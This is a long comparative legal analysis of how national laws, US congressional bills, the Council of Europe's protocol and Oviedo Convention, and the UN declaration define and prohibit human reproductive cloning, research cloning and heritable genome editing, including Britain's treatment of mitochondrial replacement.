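Canada defines a human clone by the source of its chromosomes, which avoids comparing genomes. Under the Government of Canada's *Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2012), an embryo produced by manipulating human reproductive material or a laboratory embryo is a human clone if it contains "a diploid set of chromosomes obtained from a single" human being, foetus or embryo, living or deceased. This definition has not changed since the original Act of 2004. A diploid set is the full set of chromosomes, normally 46. An ordinary embryo gets half of them from each parent, whereas a clone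 gets all of them from one source.

A court applying this definition would ask where the chromosomes came from, and laboratory records should show this. Mitochondrial DNA is irrelevant because it is not part of the diploid set. Mutations and small edits are also irrelevant because they do not change where the chromosomes came from.

But a single source does not always produce a copy. Canadian law would apparently treat a parthenogenetic embryo as a clone if its double set of chromosomes came entirely from one woman, even in a new combination. The definition also seems to cover one form of mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors move the nucleus of a fertilised egg into another egg, because all the chromosomes then come from a single earlier embryo. The procedure does not copy anyone, since the first embryo no longer exists. The German government concluded in 1998 that it was not cloning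 under German law, because the nucleus continues its development and no new individual arises.

The definition may also miss something close to a clone. If a scientist replaced one of the 46 chromosomes with one from another person, a defence lawyer could argue that the set no longer came from "a single" human being. Replacing a chromosome would be much harder than editing a gene, so this gap is smaller than Germany's.

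The Australian Parliament kept the comparison in its 2002 Act but made it easier to prove. The Act defined a "human embryo clone" as an embryo that is "a genetic copy of another living or dead human", and excluded embryos created by fertilisation. To prove that an embryo is a genetic copy, a prosecutor need only show that "the set of genes in the nuclei" of the person's cells has been copied, not that the copy is identical.

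The first rule deals with mitochondria, and the second with mutations and probably minor edits. Together they let a prosecutor rely on evidence that somebody carried out the copying, without having to compare two genomes letter by letter. This helped at the time because, as the German government had pointed out in 1998, even an elaborate genetic analysis could not establish that an embryo had the same genes as another person. Prosecutors could prove the result only by inferring it from the technique, so a ban on the result depended in practice on evidence about the method. Sequencing has since made differences much easier to find, but it cannot determine how many the law should tolerate.

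Australia's drafters also saw that excluding fertilised embryos would leave embryo splitting outside the ban, as the British Act of 2001 did. They added a provision that treats a split embryo as not created by fertilisation. The provision fits the definition slightly awkwardly, because half of a split embryo is a copy of another embryo, and the definition refers only to a "living or dead human". The German and Canadian texts list embryos and foetuses separately. An Australian court would probably overlook the difference, since the provision on splitting would otherwise have no effect.

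The 2002 Act also made it an offence to create a human embryo by any process other than fertilisation, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, compared with fifteen for creating a clone. If a defendant persuaded the court that an embryo differed too much from the original to be a copy, the prosecutor could still win a conviction for this lesser offence. The NSW Government's *Human Cloning and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003* (2003) repeats the 2002 Act's rules of proof word for word for the state of New South Wales, and Singapore's 2004 Act uses them too, according to Legal Wires.

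### Four hard cases

The table applies each text to four cases. The German column assumes that a court would accept a cloned embryo as an embryo, and the Australian column uses the Act as first passed.

| Case | 1998 protocol | Germany | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone with one gene edited | Unclear | Unclear; no if the change is substantial | Yes | Probably yes |
| Split embryo | Yes, if the aim is identical children | Yes | Yes | Yes |
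| Clone of a dead person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloned embryo that could never develop | If the maker was trying to produce a child; otherwise it depends on national law | Probably, if it can divide | Probably yes | Yes |

The second and third cases are straightforward because the drafters anticipated them. All four texts mention the dead, so nobody can argue that "another human being" has to be alive.

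Most clones fail. The Nationaler Ethikrat reported that, across mammals, at most about four per cent of transfers of a nucleus into an egg led to a birth. If a ban covered only embryos that could have survived, nearly every defendant could claim that theirs was doomed. Australia's Act explicitly rules out that defence. The protocol largely rules it out too by using the word "seeking", since somebody can seek to create a child with an embryo that has no chance of surviving. In Germany, whether the defence works depends on what "capable of development" means. In the government's report, it means that the egg can divide, which even a doomed embryo may do.

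A scientist could also cause the failure deliberately. In a method the council described, the scientist switches off a gene that an embryo needs to implant in the womb, then transfers the nucleus. The resulting embryo might develop for a few days in a dish, but it could not be born. Whether a ban should cover it depends on whether lawmakers object to cloned children or to cloned embryos.

Under Australia's amended law, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002* (2022), an embryo made without fertilisation is a "human embryo" only if it has the potential to develop until the primitive streak appears. The streak is the first trace of the body's axis and appears at about fourteen days. The Act still bars the defence that a clone could not have survived, but a defendant can now argue that the thing could not have reached the primitive streak,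 and so was never a human embryo or a clone. The prosecutor would have to prove that the particular embryo had this potential, probably by pointing to how similar embryos have developed in animals.

### A "human being" from when?

The protocol leaves the definition of "human being" to each country's law, as the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention does. If a country's law counts an embryo as a human being, the protocol bans making a cloned embryo there for any purpose. If the law counts only people who have been born, the protocol bans cloning only when it is done to produce a child.

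Governments took both positions. The Nationaler Ethikrat records that the Netherlands, when it signed, declared that it understood the term to mean only people who had been born. The German government voted for the text on the opposite understanding. It told parliament that the protocol was consistent with German law, which forbids cloning at any stage of development, including the cloning of embryos for research. The German translation may have encouraged this reading. The Council of Europe's *Zusatzprotokoll zum Übereinkommen zum Schutz der Menschenrechte und der Menschenwürde* (1998) translates "human beings" as *menschliche Lebewesen*, literally "human living beings", which includes embryos more naturally than the English does. But this translation is unofficial, and only the English and French texts are binding.

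Leaving the term open made a quick agreement possible. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the protocol in November 1997, nine months after Dolly was announced. The German federal government reported that putting the ban in a planned protocol on embryo protection instead would have taken considerably longer. Despite its vote, Germany had still not signed the convention or the protocol in 2004.

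The Dutch reading also creates a gap outside research. Suppose a scientist clones a miscarried foetus from one of its cells, and the clone is born. The child has the same nuclear genes as the foetus. But if only those who have been born are human beings, the foetus was not "another human being", and the protocol does not apply. German and Canadian law avoid this gap by explicitly banning the copying of embryos and foetuses too.

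### Near copies

The edited clone is the most difficult of the four cases, and the German government thought it exposed a serious gap in the law. By 1997 scientists had combined editing with cloning in sheep. They added the gene for a human clotting factor to cells from a sheep foetus, selected the cells in which the change had worked, and cloned lambs from them. Anyone who did this with human cells, and changed enough that the clone no longer had "the same genetic information", would not be guilty of cloning. The Act's separate ban on altering the germline would not cover this either, because it applies only if someone uses the altered cell for fertilisation. The government concluded that a researcher could make any number of human embryos in this way without committing a crime.

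The government then tried to work out how much genetic difference should stop an embryo from being a clone. It considered whether ten per cent would be enough, whether the law should depend on how many genes had changed or on which ones, and at what point a scientist would know that he was breaking it. The question is harder because even identical twins can differ genetically. The report mentions about a dozen pairs worldwide in which one twin is male and the other female because of a chromosome mutation. The government decided that any line would be arbitrary and probably impossible to define.

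According to the ethics council, two unrelated people of the same sex differ in only about 0.1% of their DNA letters. A law that treated anyone with less than a ten per cent difference from another person as a copy would make every human being a clone of every other. A much stricter limit would avoid that, but it would still treat a change in one vital gene as trivial and thousands of harmless changes as important.

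The government recommended replacing the identity test with a ban on causing a human embryo to arise in any way other than "directly" through the fertilisation of a human egg by human sperm. Britain adopted a similar rule in 2001 but left out the word "directly", which would have covered embryo splitting. The government argued that cloning is wrong because one person decides another's genes, and that someone who edits a clone does this even more thoroughly. It did not think genetic sameness was the real objection, since identical twins are the same and nobody thinks less of them. The Bundestag did not adopt the proposal, and section 6 in lexmea's *Embryonenschutzgesetz* still refers to the same genetic information.

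Deleting the identity test is not enough. A South African law quoted in *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) defines reproductive cloning as "manipulation of genetic material in order to achieve the reproduction" of a human being. If "reproduction" means having a child, the definition covers editing an ordinary embryo, which is not cloning. If it means copying someone, a court still has to decide how close the copy must be.

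An identity test has advantages over a rule about fertilisation. It covers split embryos without special wording, and it need not ban parthenogenesis, which produces no copy. It also keeps the offence close to what most people mean by cloning. But it needs a tolerance for near copies, especially those changed deliberately, because a cloner could edit a gene just to put an embryo outside the law, whereas he could not count on a chance mutation to do so. Canada's definition handles small edits best, because they do not alter where the chromosomes came from. Australia's rules of proof probably work too, but they set no limit on how different a "copy" may be. If a clone were heavily edited, the court would still have to draw the line that the German government had found impossible to draw.

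## Banning reproduction while allowing research

The 1998 protocol left each country to decide whether a cloned embryo in a dish is already a "human being". Members of the US Congress and diplomats at the United Nations tried to settle that question for everyone. Nearly all of them wanted a binding ban on cloned babies, but neither body produced one. American lawmakers agreed that nobody should clone a person, as VOA's *House Votes to Ban Cloning* (2001) reported, but disagreed about cloning embryos to look for cures.

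The split appeared within a year of the news about Dolly. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a history written by opponents of all cloning, describes two Senate bills from early 1998, neither of which came to a vote. Ben Nighthorse Campbell's bill would have outlawed cloning for research, therapy or pregnancy, while Dianne Feinstein's would have outlawed only implanting a cloned embryo in a woman's uterus and would have explicitly protected research.

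### What each side objected to

The total ban that came closest to becoming law was H.R. 2505, which Representative Dave Weldon sponsored in 2001. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* (2001), defined cloning by both method and result, as nuclear transfer that produces an organism "genetically virtually identical" to an existing or previously existing human. The word "virtually" allowed for differences in mitochondrial DNA. The most disputed words, which were in parentheses, included an organism "at any stage of development", so creating the embryo would have been a crime. The maximum sentence was ten years in prison.

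Supporters argued that a narrower ban would be impossible to police. In the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* (2001), the Republican majority predicted that laboratories would stockpile cloned embryos and trade them without anyone knowing. The majority argued that because implantation is fairly easy and happens in private, the law could stop cloning effectively only at the start.

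Ten Democrats dissented, writing that anyone willing to break a law against implanting a clone would also break a law against making one. A pregnancy and a birth are much harder to hide than an embryo in a dish. A fertility doctor had testified that every advanced IVF laboratory had the technology for nuclear transfer, and there were 55 such laboratories in New York City alone.

The Democrats were right about detection, but police who learn of a cloned child at birth are too late to prevent the birth. A government that discovered the pregnancy could do so only by forcing an abortion. The majority's fear of stockpiled embryos is reasonable if nobody tracks them. Britain tracked them by licensing laboratories, and a 2001 bill by Representative James Greenwood would have limited research cloning to registered researchers.

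The dissenters also noticed that H.R. 2505 did not make it an offence to implant a cloned embryo. This gap was smaller than it sounds, because a doctor who had not made the embryo would have to get it from someone else, and the bill made it a crime to receive one "for any purpose".

Opponents of research cloning also had a moral objection. If the law lets scientists make cloned embryos but bans implanting them, the embryos can only be destroyed or kept frozen forever. The New Atlantis quotes the ethicist Gilbert Meilaender, who said such laws would "create a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". The argument persuades only people who think an early embryo is a human being, but many legislators did. Representative Brian Kerns tried to avoid the problem in 2001 with a bill against cloning "with the intent of implanting" the result. The bill did not require anyone to destroy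 an embryo, but a scientist who made one for research and later changed his mind could apparently have implanted it without violating the ban.

Supporters of research cloning objected that a total ban would forbid useful medicine in order to stop reproductive cloning. The National Institutes of Health had found that stem cells from an embryo cloned from the patient's own cells would avoid rejection by the immune system. The committee's majority replied that adult stem cells were already treating patients and made cloned embryos unnecessary. The bill also banned importing "any product derived from such embryo", and the Democrats pointed out that someone who brought in a British cancer cure made from cloned embryos could go to prison for ten years.

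The majority suggested that scientists could persuade a later Congress to lift the ban. The dissenting Democrats' best argument was their reply that nobody could show what research cloning was good for while it was a crime to try it. The committee rejected a proposal for the ban to expire after five years. H.R. 2505 ordered a government study within four years, but the study would have had to rely on animal experiments and foreign laboratories.

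Much of the medical case for research cloning weakened after 2007, when scientists turned ordinary human cells into cells that behave like embryonic stem cells, without making an embryo. Neither side could have counted on this discovery. It came six years before anyone obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo.

The Democrats also feared in their dissent that the bill might ban a fertility treatment in which doctors add fluid from a donor's egg, including some of its mitochondria, to a patient's egg. This complaint was weak, because the bill covered only reproduction "not initiated by the union of oocyte and sperm", and children born after this treatment come from fertilised eggs. The majority could have removed any doubt without compromising its own aims, but the committee voted 17 to 10 against an amendment protecting fertility treatment.

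### The votes in Congress

The House voted on both kinds of ban in 2001 and 2003. Each time it rejected a substitute by Greenwood that would have banned only reproductive cloning, and then passed Weldon's bill. In 2007 it voted on a bill by Representative Diana DeGette that would have banned only implantation.

| Year | Ban on all cloning | Ban on reproductive cloning only |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Passed, 265 to 162 | Failed, 178 to 249 |
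| 2003 | Passed, 241 to 155 | Failed, 174 to 231 |
| 2007 | No vote | Failed, 204 to 213 |

The 2001 figures are in Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 302* and *107th Congress > House > Vote 300*. The parties were divided, but not completely. ProPublica's *House Vote 37* shows that 23 Republicans supported the narrower ban in 2003 and 35 Democrats opposed it.

The Senate never voted on either version. Sam Brownback introduced a counterpart to Weldon's bill, and in April 2002 Republicans Arlen Specter and Orrin Hatch joined Democrats Feinstein and Edward Kennedy in introducing a rival bill that allowed research. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), President Bush endorsed Brownback's bill on the same day that forty Nobel laureates publicly opposed it. Weldon's first bill expired when that Congress ended, and the Senate took no action on his second.

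Congress has never made it a federal crime to clone a baby. The Food and Drug Administration claims the power to stop anyone who tries, on the theory that a cloned embryo is a drug or a biological product. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) reports that some legal scholars find little basis for that claim.

### One word with two meanings

State legislatures passed bans but defined cloning differently. California ties its definition to starting a pregnancy, and its law specifically permits research cloning. Missouri's voters went further in 2006 by writing a definition into the state constitution. It defines cloning a human being as implanting in a uterus, to start a pregnancy, anything other than the product of a woman's egg and a man's sperm.

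This is close to the British offence of 2001, except that the British Act did not redefine "cloning". Under Missouri's definition, a scientist who makes a cloned embryo for its stem cells has not cloned a human being, but in South Dakota, which bans both reproductive and research cloning, the same scientist has committed a crime. Politicians in both states can truthfully say that they have banned human cloning, so a voter cannot tell from that statement whether the ban covers research.

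The New Atlantis, writing after 2013, counted seven states that banned all cloning and ten that banned only reproductive cloning, while more than half of states had no law. Such counts depend on how the reader interprets vague terms. The New Atlantis puts Virginia among the seven, but the Congressional Research Service had called the state's position unclear because its law uses "human being" without defining it.

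Bernard Lo, who chaired a group that set research standards for California's stem cell programme, and several colleagues compared cloning laws and recommendations. They found that different rules targeted nuclear transfer, genetic identity, replication, implantation or asexual reproduction. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* reports that they recommended banning the implantation of anything that can develop into a whole organism and is nearly identical genetically to a human being, living or dead. Such a ban would not restrict research and would apply whatever technique was used, but a court would still have to decide how close "nearly identical" is.

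### A treaty that became a declaration

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning alone. They had reason to expect agreement. Hansard (2001) records that the British minister Hazel Blears told MPs in November that science ministers meeting at UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, had unanimously reaffirmed the prohibition of reproductive cloning. UNESCO's bioethics committee had treated embryonic stem cell research separately and did not recommend international rules on it, because countries disagreed about the status of the embryo.

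The two questions were soon debated together. By 2003 Costa Rica had drafted a treaty against all human cloning, and the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists 45 states, including the United States, behind a resolution for a total ban. Fourteen others, among them Belgium, Britain, China and Japan, backed a rival resolution that would have left research to national law. The dispute was partly an extension of the American one. UN News' *General Assembly asked to consider draft resolution on human cloning* describes a proposal for the wider treaty, sponsored by 57 states, that listed permitted uses of cloning in almost the same words as H.R. 2505.

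On 6 November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. France and Germany had started the treaty discussion but voted to postpone it, probably because they expected the wider version to win. The General Assembly returned to the subject a year earlier than planned, but by November 2004 its members had given up on a treaty and agreed to work on a declaration instead.

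The General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human ..." and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case all cloning is incompatible with dignity and states should ban all of it. It can also mean "to the extent that", in which case states need to ban only the incompatible forms, and each government can decide which those are.

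Governments disagreed about what the UN declaration on human cloning prohibited. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarises their statements after the committee vote in February 2005. The American delegate described the text as a call to prohibit all cloning. Russia's delegate had also voted for it, but hoped that states would leave room for research cloning. Britain voted against it because it could be read as a total ban, and Venezuela because it did not clearly ban reproductive cloning. Canada and Norway, which prohibited both reproductive and research cloning at home, also objected. Belgium's proposal to replace the disputed paragraph had failed by 52 votes to 55.

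The General Assembly adopted the non-binding declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. C-Fam had campaigned for the total ban, and its article *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human* called the declaration a "historic pro-life victory". Britain said its stem cell research would continue as before, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

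The Council of Europe's protocol was also ambiguous, but it became a binding treaty. It left "human being" undefined, which created doubt only about embryos and foetuses. In the declaration, the ambiguous phrase qualifies the whole instruction. Reproductive cloning appears only in the declaration's preamble, not in its operative paragraphs. Belgium had to propose that wording, and 47 states voted against it.

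### Did the wider ban cost the narrower one?

Singapore's delegate complained in 2005 that states that wanted to ban research had "hijacked" the shared wish to ban reproductive cloning. Many supporters of research made much the same complaint about Congress.

The House votes of 2001 and 2003 are poor evidence for this, because members who rejected Greenwood's narrower substitute were about to pass a wider ban. The vote on DeGette's bill in 2007 is a better test. No wider ban was on offer that day, so the 213 members who voted against the bill were voting to leave reproductive cloning without a federal ban. Some may have been objecting to the procedure, which allowed no amendments and required a two-thirds majority. But procedure is unlikely to explain most of those votes, given how the same dispute had gone before.

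A defender of the total ban could reply that stopping cloned babies was never the main aim, and the evidence supports this. Human Life Action, an anti-abortion group, told its supporters that the pro-life vote on Greenwood's ban was "no". Baptist Press reported that in February 2003 President Bush opposed any measure that would allow cloned embryos to be created for research. The New Atlantis' *The Case Against Cloning-for-Biomedical-Research* objects that this research makes embryos for a purpose that requires destroying them. For people who ranked the harms this way, a ban on implantation alone could have been worse than no ban, because it would have seemed to endorse the research and would have removed the most popular reason for passing the wider bill.

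The research side also preferred no law to the wrong law, since it could have had a ban on cloned babies by accepting Weldon's bill. But that bill would have criminalized research that was legal, while DeGette's would have left research cloning legal. Those who defeated DeGette's bill therefore gave up a ban on cloned babies without protecting any embryos. They could still hope for a total ban later, but none passed.

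Combining reproductive and research cloning in one ban probably kept the United States from passing a federal ban, although many of those responsible took that risk deliberately. It is less clear that the United Nations could have agreed on a narrower treaty. The states that wanted a total ban had 79 votes in 2003 and could have tried to widen any draft. A treaty against reproductive cloning would still have left them free to ban research at home, so their refusal is hard to explain unless protecting embryos mattered more to them than preventing the birth of cloned babies.

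Britain succeeded in treating reproduction and research as separate questions. Gillott (2001), in *Phoney debate about cloning*, observed that the emergency bill "quite cannily" blocked reproductive cloning without blocking research. Parliament could do this quickly because it had already accepted embryo research under licence, whereas Congress had reached no such settlement.

### What the history of cloning predicts

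Kerry Lynn Macintosh, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks that reproductive cloning should be legal. BioEdge's *Cloning Ban Unconstitutional, Says California Academic* reports that the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, praising her book, blamed abortion politics for making cloning one of the most widely outlawed activities in the world. Abortion politics cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain and other countries that welcomed research cloning banned reproductive cloning too.

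In 2024 Macintosh compared cloning with heritable genome editing and gave a broader account of the opposition to cloning. People objected partly because cloning is asexual reproduction and because they wrongly thought it copied a person. Cloning also became associated with research that destroyed embryos for their stem cells. An edited child still has two genetic parents, and editing largely avoided the stem cell dispute because scientists had learned to make and edit stem cells without embryos.

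She predicts fierce opposition to techniques that people strongly associate with destroying embryos, such as the form of mitochondrial replacement that uses up two fertilised eggs to make one. Another such technique is growing eggs and sperm in the laboratory, which could let a couple create hundreds of embryos and discard nearly all of them after genetic tests. She expects less resistance to editing that corrects a serious disease caused by a single gene. She thinks that if Congress lifted the budget restriction that now keeps such editing out of American clinical trials, legislators would not replace it with a ban. Enhancement would be more contentious, but Congress could avoid that debate by leaving the restriction in place.

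Her account explains why cloning attracted so many bills better than it explains which of them became law. The link with embryo research drew determined campaigners to the subject, but it also divided a majority that would otherwise have banned cloned babies. A technique without that link may have fewer opponents and still be easier to ban. Editing has some connection to embryo research too, since scientists who want to make it safe for reproduction will have to test it on embryos that they then discard. Her prediction concerns American legislators, whereas the European states bound by the Oviedo Convention already had a ban.

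## Defining a heritable change to the genome

The European ban is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention. It allows scientists and doctors to modify a human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes", and only if they do not aim to introduce "any modification in the genome of any descendants". The first condition covers body cells too, so it rules out editing an athlete's muscles for extra strength. On the usual reading of the second condition, set out in *germline engineering and human rights*, nobody may make a change that descendants would inherit, even to prevent a lethal disease.

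### Whose descendants?

Because of the word "aim," Article 13 allows ordinary medical treatment even when a doctor foresees a change to the germline, as long as she is not trying to cause it. Radiotherapy and chemotherapy, for example, can damage the DNA in a patient's eggs or sperm, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report to the convention states that the article does not rule out treatments with such unwanted side effects.

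Scott and Wilkinson (2017), in *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity*, pointed out that this leaves room for argument. Supporters of mitochondrial replacement in Britain wanted to prevent the birth of a sick child, and added that later generations would benefit too. This later benefit could be a secondary aim or just a foreseen effect. In 2024 Rosamund Scott extended the point to editing. She argued that a scientist who edits an embryo aims to change that embryo's genome, and that any change in the resulting person's children is arguably an "effect" and not an "aim". Editing to prevent a serious disease might then be compatible with the convention.

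Her argument works only if "descendants" means the embryo's descendants. If it means the parents' descendants, the edited child is one of them, and the scientist is trying to change that child's genome. The explanatory report supports this second meaning, because it treats any genetic modification of sperm or eggs for fertilisation as prohibited. It would be odd if the same edit became lawful a few hours later, after the sperm had entered the egg. Embryo editing also isn't much like cancer treatment, because radiotherapy would work just as well if it did not affect the sperm, whereas an edit to an embryo prevents disease only by changing the child's genome.

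The Council of Europe's bioethics committee began to re-examine Article 13 in 2020. It decided against amending the text, and in 2022 its successor issued clarifications instead. According to the clarifications, nobody may use "gametes [eggs and sperm], embryos or their precursors" for procreation after an intervention that seeks to change the genome of descendants. Scott thinks the clarifications leave the status of heritable editing unclear. That view gives too little weight to the express mention of embryos, but the original difficulty remains, because anyone who denies that embryo editing seeks to change descendants can also deny that the rule applies to it.

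The clarifications also have less authority than *Genome Editing in Human Gametes and Embryos* gives them when it treats them as, in effect, the legislator's official interpretation. A committee of experts agreed on them and presented them to the member governments' representatives only "for information". They are not binding, and neither is the explanatory report they supplement.

The clarifications did settle whether scientists may modify embryos in laboratory research. The explanatory report had allowed them to modify sperm and eggs not intended for procreation, with approval from an ethics committee or regulator, but had not mentioned embryos. The clarifications extend the same conditions to embryos. Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez (2019) had already argued in *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention* that Article 13 permits basic research, but despite their title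 they accepted that it forbids transferring an edited embryo to a womb.

A rule that bans an act would avoid most of these disputes. Schennach's (2023) report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, *Heritable genome editing in human beings*, recommended a ban on establishing a pregnancy with embryos, germline cells or their precursors after "intentional genome editing of their nuclear DNA". A prosecutor would have to prove that somebody intentionally edited the DNA and that somebody started a pregnancy, but not that anyone intended later generations to inherit the edit.

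### Restoring a healthy gene

The meaning of "modification" is also uncertain. Suppose both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene that causes cystic fibrosis. Each child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two faulty copies and being ill, and a one-in-four chance of inheriting none. If a scientist repairs both copies in an affected embryo, the couple could have passed on the repaired versions by chance. Bernardo Álvarez (2026), in *Human germline genome editing*, uses cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease to argue that such edits introduce no new variant. In her view, they manipulate natural randomness and do not modify the genome of descendants.

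She is comparing the edited embryo with the children the couple might have had. The more natural comparison is with the same embryo before the edit, and by that standard the repair is a modification. Article 13 also refers to "any" modification, with no exception for common or healthy variants.

Her reading would also help few of the couples who most need editing. If a couple can conceive a healthy child by luck, doctors can usually test several embryos and transfer a healthy one. Editing matters most in the cases, which Schennach calls very rare, where no embryo will be healthy, for example because both parents have cystic fibrosis. These couples could not have produced the healthy combination by luck, short of a new mutation, so the argument from natural randomness fails for them.

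### The offences in Germany, Canada and Australia

Germany's Embryo Protection Act, Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act and Australia's cloning statute all criminalize heritable changes to the genome. None has an exception for restoring a healthy variant. They differ in which act they forbid and in what the offender must have known or intended.

| Law | Forbidden act | State of mind | Editing that stays in the laboratory |
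|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 5 | Altering a germline cell's hereditary information, or fertilising with an altered egg or sperm | Intention | Legal for eggs and sperm if fertilisation is ruled out, but not for embryos |
| Canada, section 5(1)(f) | Altering a cell's genome so that the change can pass to descendants | Knowledge | Illegal for embryos |
| Australia, section 15 | Altering a cell's genome so that the change is heritable | Intention that descendants inherit it | Probably legal under licence |

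The Australian entry is tentative because the country's statutes may be ambiguous. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* summarises an article by Olga Pandos of Adelaide Law School, who argues that this ambiguity leaves researchers unsure of their liability and may deter them from some projects.

Eggs and sperm grown from stem cells show why it matters which act a law bans. Suppose a scientist reprograms a patient's skin cell into a stem cell and edits it, and a colleague later turns it into sperm. German law defines germline cells as those in the line that leads from a fertilised egg to a person's own eggs and sperm. A reprogrammed skin cell is probably not one, so the editing may be legal. But using the resulting sperm to fertilise an egg is a separate offence.

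Canada's clause covers only the person who makes the alteration. The change must be "capable of being transmitted to descendants", according to the text that Baylis and colleagues reproduce. In 2004 nobody could turn a human stem cell into sperm, so an edit to a stem cell could not be passed on. Once somebody can, almost any edited stem cell arguably meets the test, even if the scientist is only studying diabetes. The scientist might reply that a cell line in a dish is no longer a cell "of a human being". A colleague who then uses the sperm to make a baby has altered nothing, so may fall outside the clause. Australia's offence excludes the diabetes researcher because it requires an intention that descendants inherit the change. Australia deals with the colleague through a separate offence of placing an embryo with such an alteration in a woman.

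Scientists can also change how genes work without changing their sequence. Cells switch genes on and off partly by attaching small chemical groups to DNA or to the proteins it is wound around. The body erases most of these marks between generations, but some survive. Canada's Act defines a genome as the whole DNA sequence of a cell, so changing these marks does not count as altering the genome. Germany's phrase "hereditary information" could include marks that a child inherits. The British permitted list requires unaltered DNA. It might therefore exclude attaching a chemical group to the DNA, which arguably alters it, but not attaching one to the surrounding proteins, which does not. Neither Article 13 nor the clarifications address such changes.

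Accidental edits are easier to handle. A gene therapy meant for the liver might also reach some of the patient's sperm. German law exempts vaccination, radiotherapy, chemotherapy and other treatments that are not intended to alter germline cells, and Australia's law has the same effect because it requires intention. Canada's law, which uses the word "knowingly", gives a doctor less protection if she knows that the therapy will reach some sperm. Panama punishes even negligent genetic modification, with a fine of 30 to 100 days' salary.

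Read literally, the British list's rule on unaltered DNA has a consequence that its drafters probably did not intend. If a gene therapy accidentally changed a man's sperm and he later needed fertility treatment, the rule would stop a clinic from using that sperm, although he could lawfully conceive a child at home. A court would probably take "altered" to mean deliberately altered, but the Act does not include the word "deliberately".

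### Mitochondrial replacement in Britain

British regulators had to decide whether mitochondrial replacement was a banned alteration before Parliament had considered it. In 2005 a Newcastle fertility centre wanted to study pronuclear transfer. In this technique, scientists move the two pronuclei, which hold the parents' chromosomes, from a newly fertilised egg with faulty mitochondria to a donated fertilised egg whose own pronuclei have been removed. The HFEA first refused a licence, and the centre appealed.

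Scott and Wilkinson describe how the HFEA's appeal committee concluded that two clauses of the original 1990 Act did not prohibit pronuclear transfer. The nucleus clause prohibited replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo. The committee held that this did not cover pronuclear transfer, because a newly fertilised egg has two pronuclei and never a single nucleus. The other clause prohibited "altering the genetic structure of any cell" of an embryo. The committee called "genetic structure" ambiguous and read it as referring to nuclear genes that produce heritable characteristics, because it thought Parliament had wanted to stop people from choosing a child's characteristics. On this reading, changing an embryo's mitochondria would alter its genetic "composition" but not its "structure".

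Part of this reasoning was weak. The committee said that the nuclear material "overrides" the DNA in the mitochondria, but if that were true, faulty mitochondrial genes would do no harm and nobody would need to replace them. The decision allowed the research to go ahead, but it also made the ban narrower than its words suggested.

Parliament rewrote the ban in 2008. The amended Act refers to altering "the nuclear or mitochondrial DNA" of a cell in an embryo, rather than its "genetic structure". Parliament also let ministers make exceptions by regulation, treating an egg or embryo as permitted even if it has undergone "a prescribed process designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease".

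While the bill was before Parliament, critics warned that this power could allow reproductive cloning. The Christian Institute's *Bill loophole could allow full cloning* reported that even Evan Harris, a leading opponent of the pro-life side, thought the Act itself should ban cloning completely, although he did not believe any Parliament would approve regulations allowing it. The Department of Health replied that the power could be used only for "curing an embryo or an egg" of mitochondrial disease and that the government would not use it to permit cloning.

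The warning was politically far-fetched but had some basis in the text. A woman with faulty mitochondria could in principle use a donor's egg to have a healthy clone of herself, which would avoid passing on her disease. The power probably does not cover this, because it excuses what someone has done to an egg or embryo, not the absence of fertilisation. Copying an embryo fits the power more closely. If scientists moved the nuclei of an eight-cell embryo into eight donor eggs whose own nuclei had been removed, they would avoid the faulty mitochondria and could produce eight identical children. The power as enacted does not mention cloning, so the main protection is that both Houses must approve any regulations.

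The UK Parliament approved the first set of regulations in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords. The regulations allow maternal spindle transfer, in which scientists move the mother's chromosomes into a donor's egg before fertilisation, and pronuclear transfer. The HFEA must find a significant risk of serious disease in each case, and nobody may alter the DNA in any other way.

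During the debate the government insisted that the procedure was not genetic modification. Its working definition of the term covered only germline changes to nuclear DNA that later generations can inherit. In September 2014 a parliamentary question asked it to include mitochondrial DNA. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* records the reply that no universally agreed definition existed and that ministers had "no current plans" to revise theirs. The chief medical officer, Sally Davies, agreed that the procedure was "clearly a germline modification" but distinguished the mitochondrial genes from the nuclear DNA that "makes us who we are". Other supporters stressed that the procedure replaces a whole natural set of mitochondria without rewriting any sequence. Ted Morrow, a scientist, asked, "if it is germline modification, how can it not be genetic?"

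The working definition gave ministers political cover but had no legal effect. Parliament had already named mitochondrial DNA in the ban and provided for an exception, so ministers did not need to show that the procedure fell outside the ban. Scott and Wilkinson connect the definition to long-standing international opposition to germline modification, and one MP, Sir Edward Leigh, asked whether Britain wanted to become "a rogue state in terms of bioethics".

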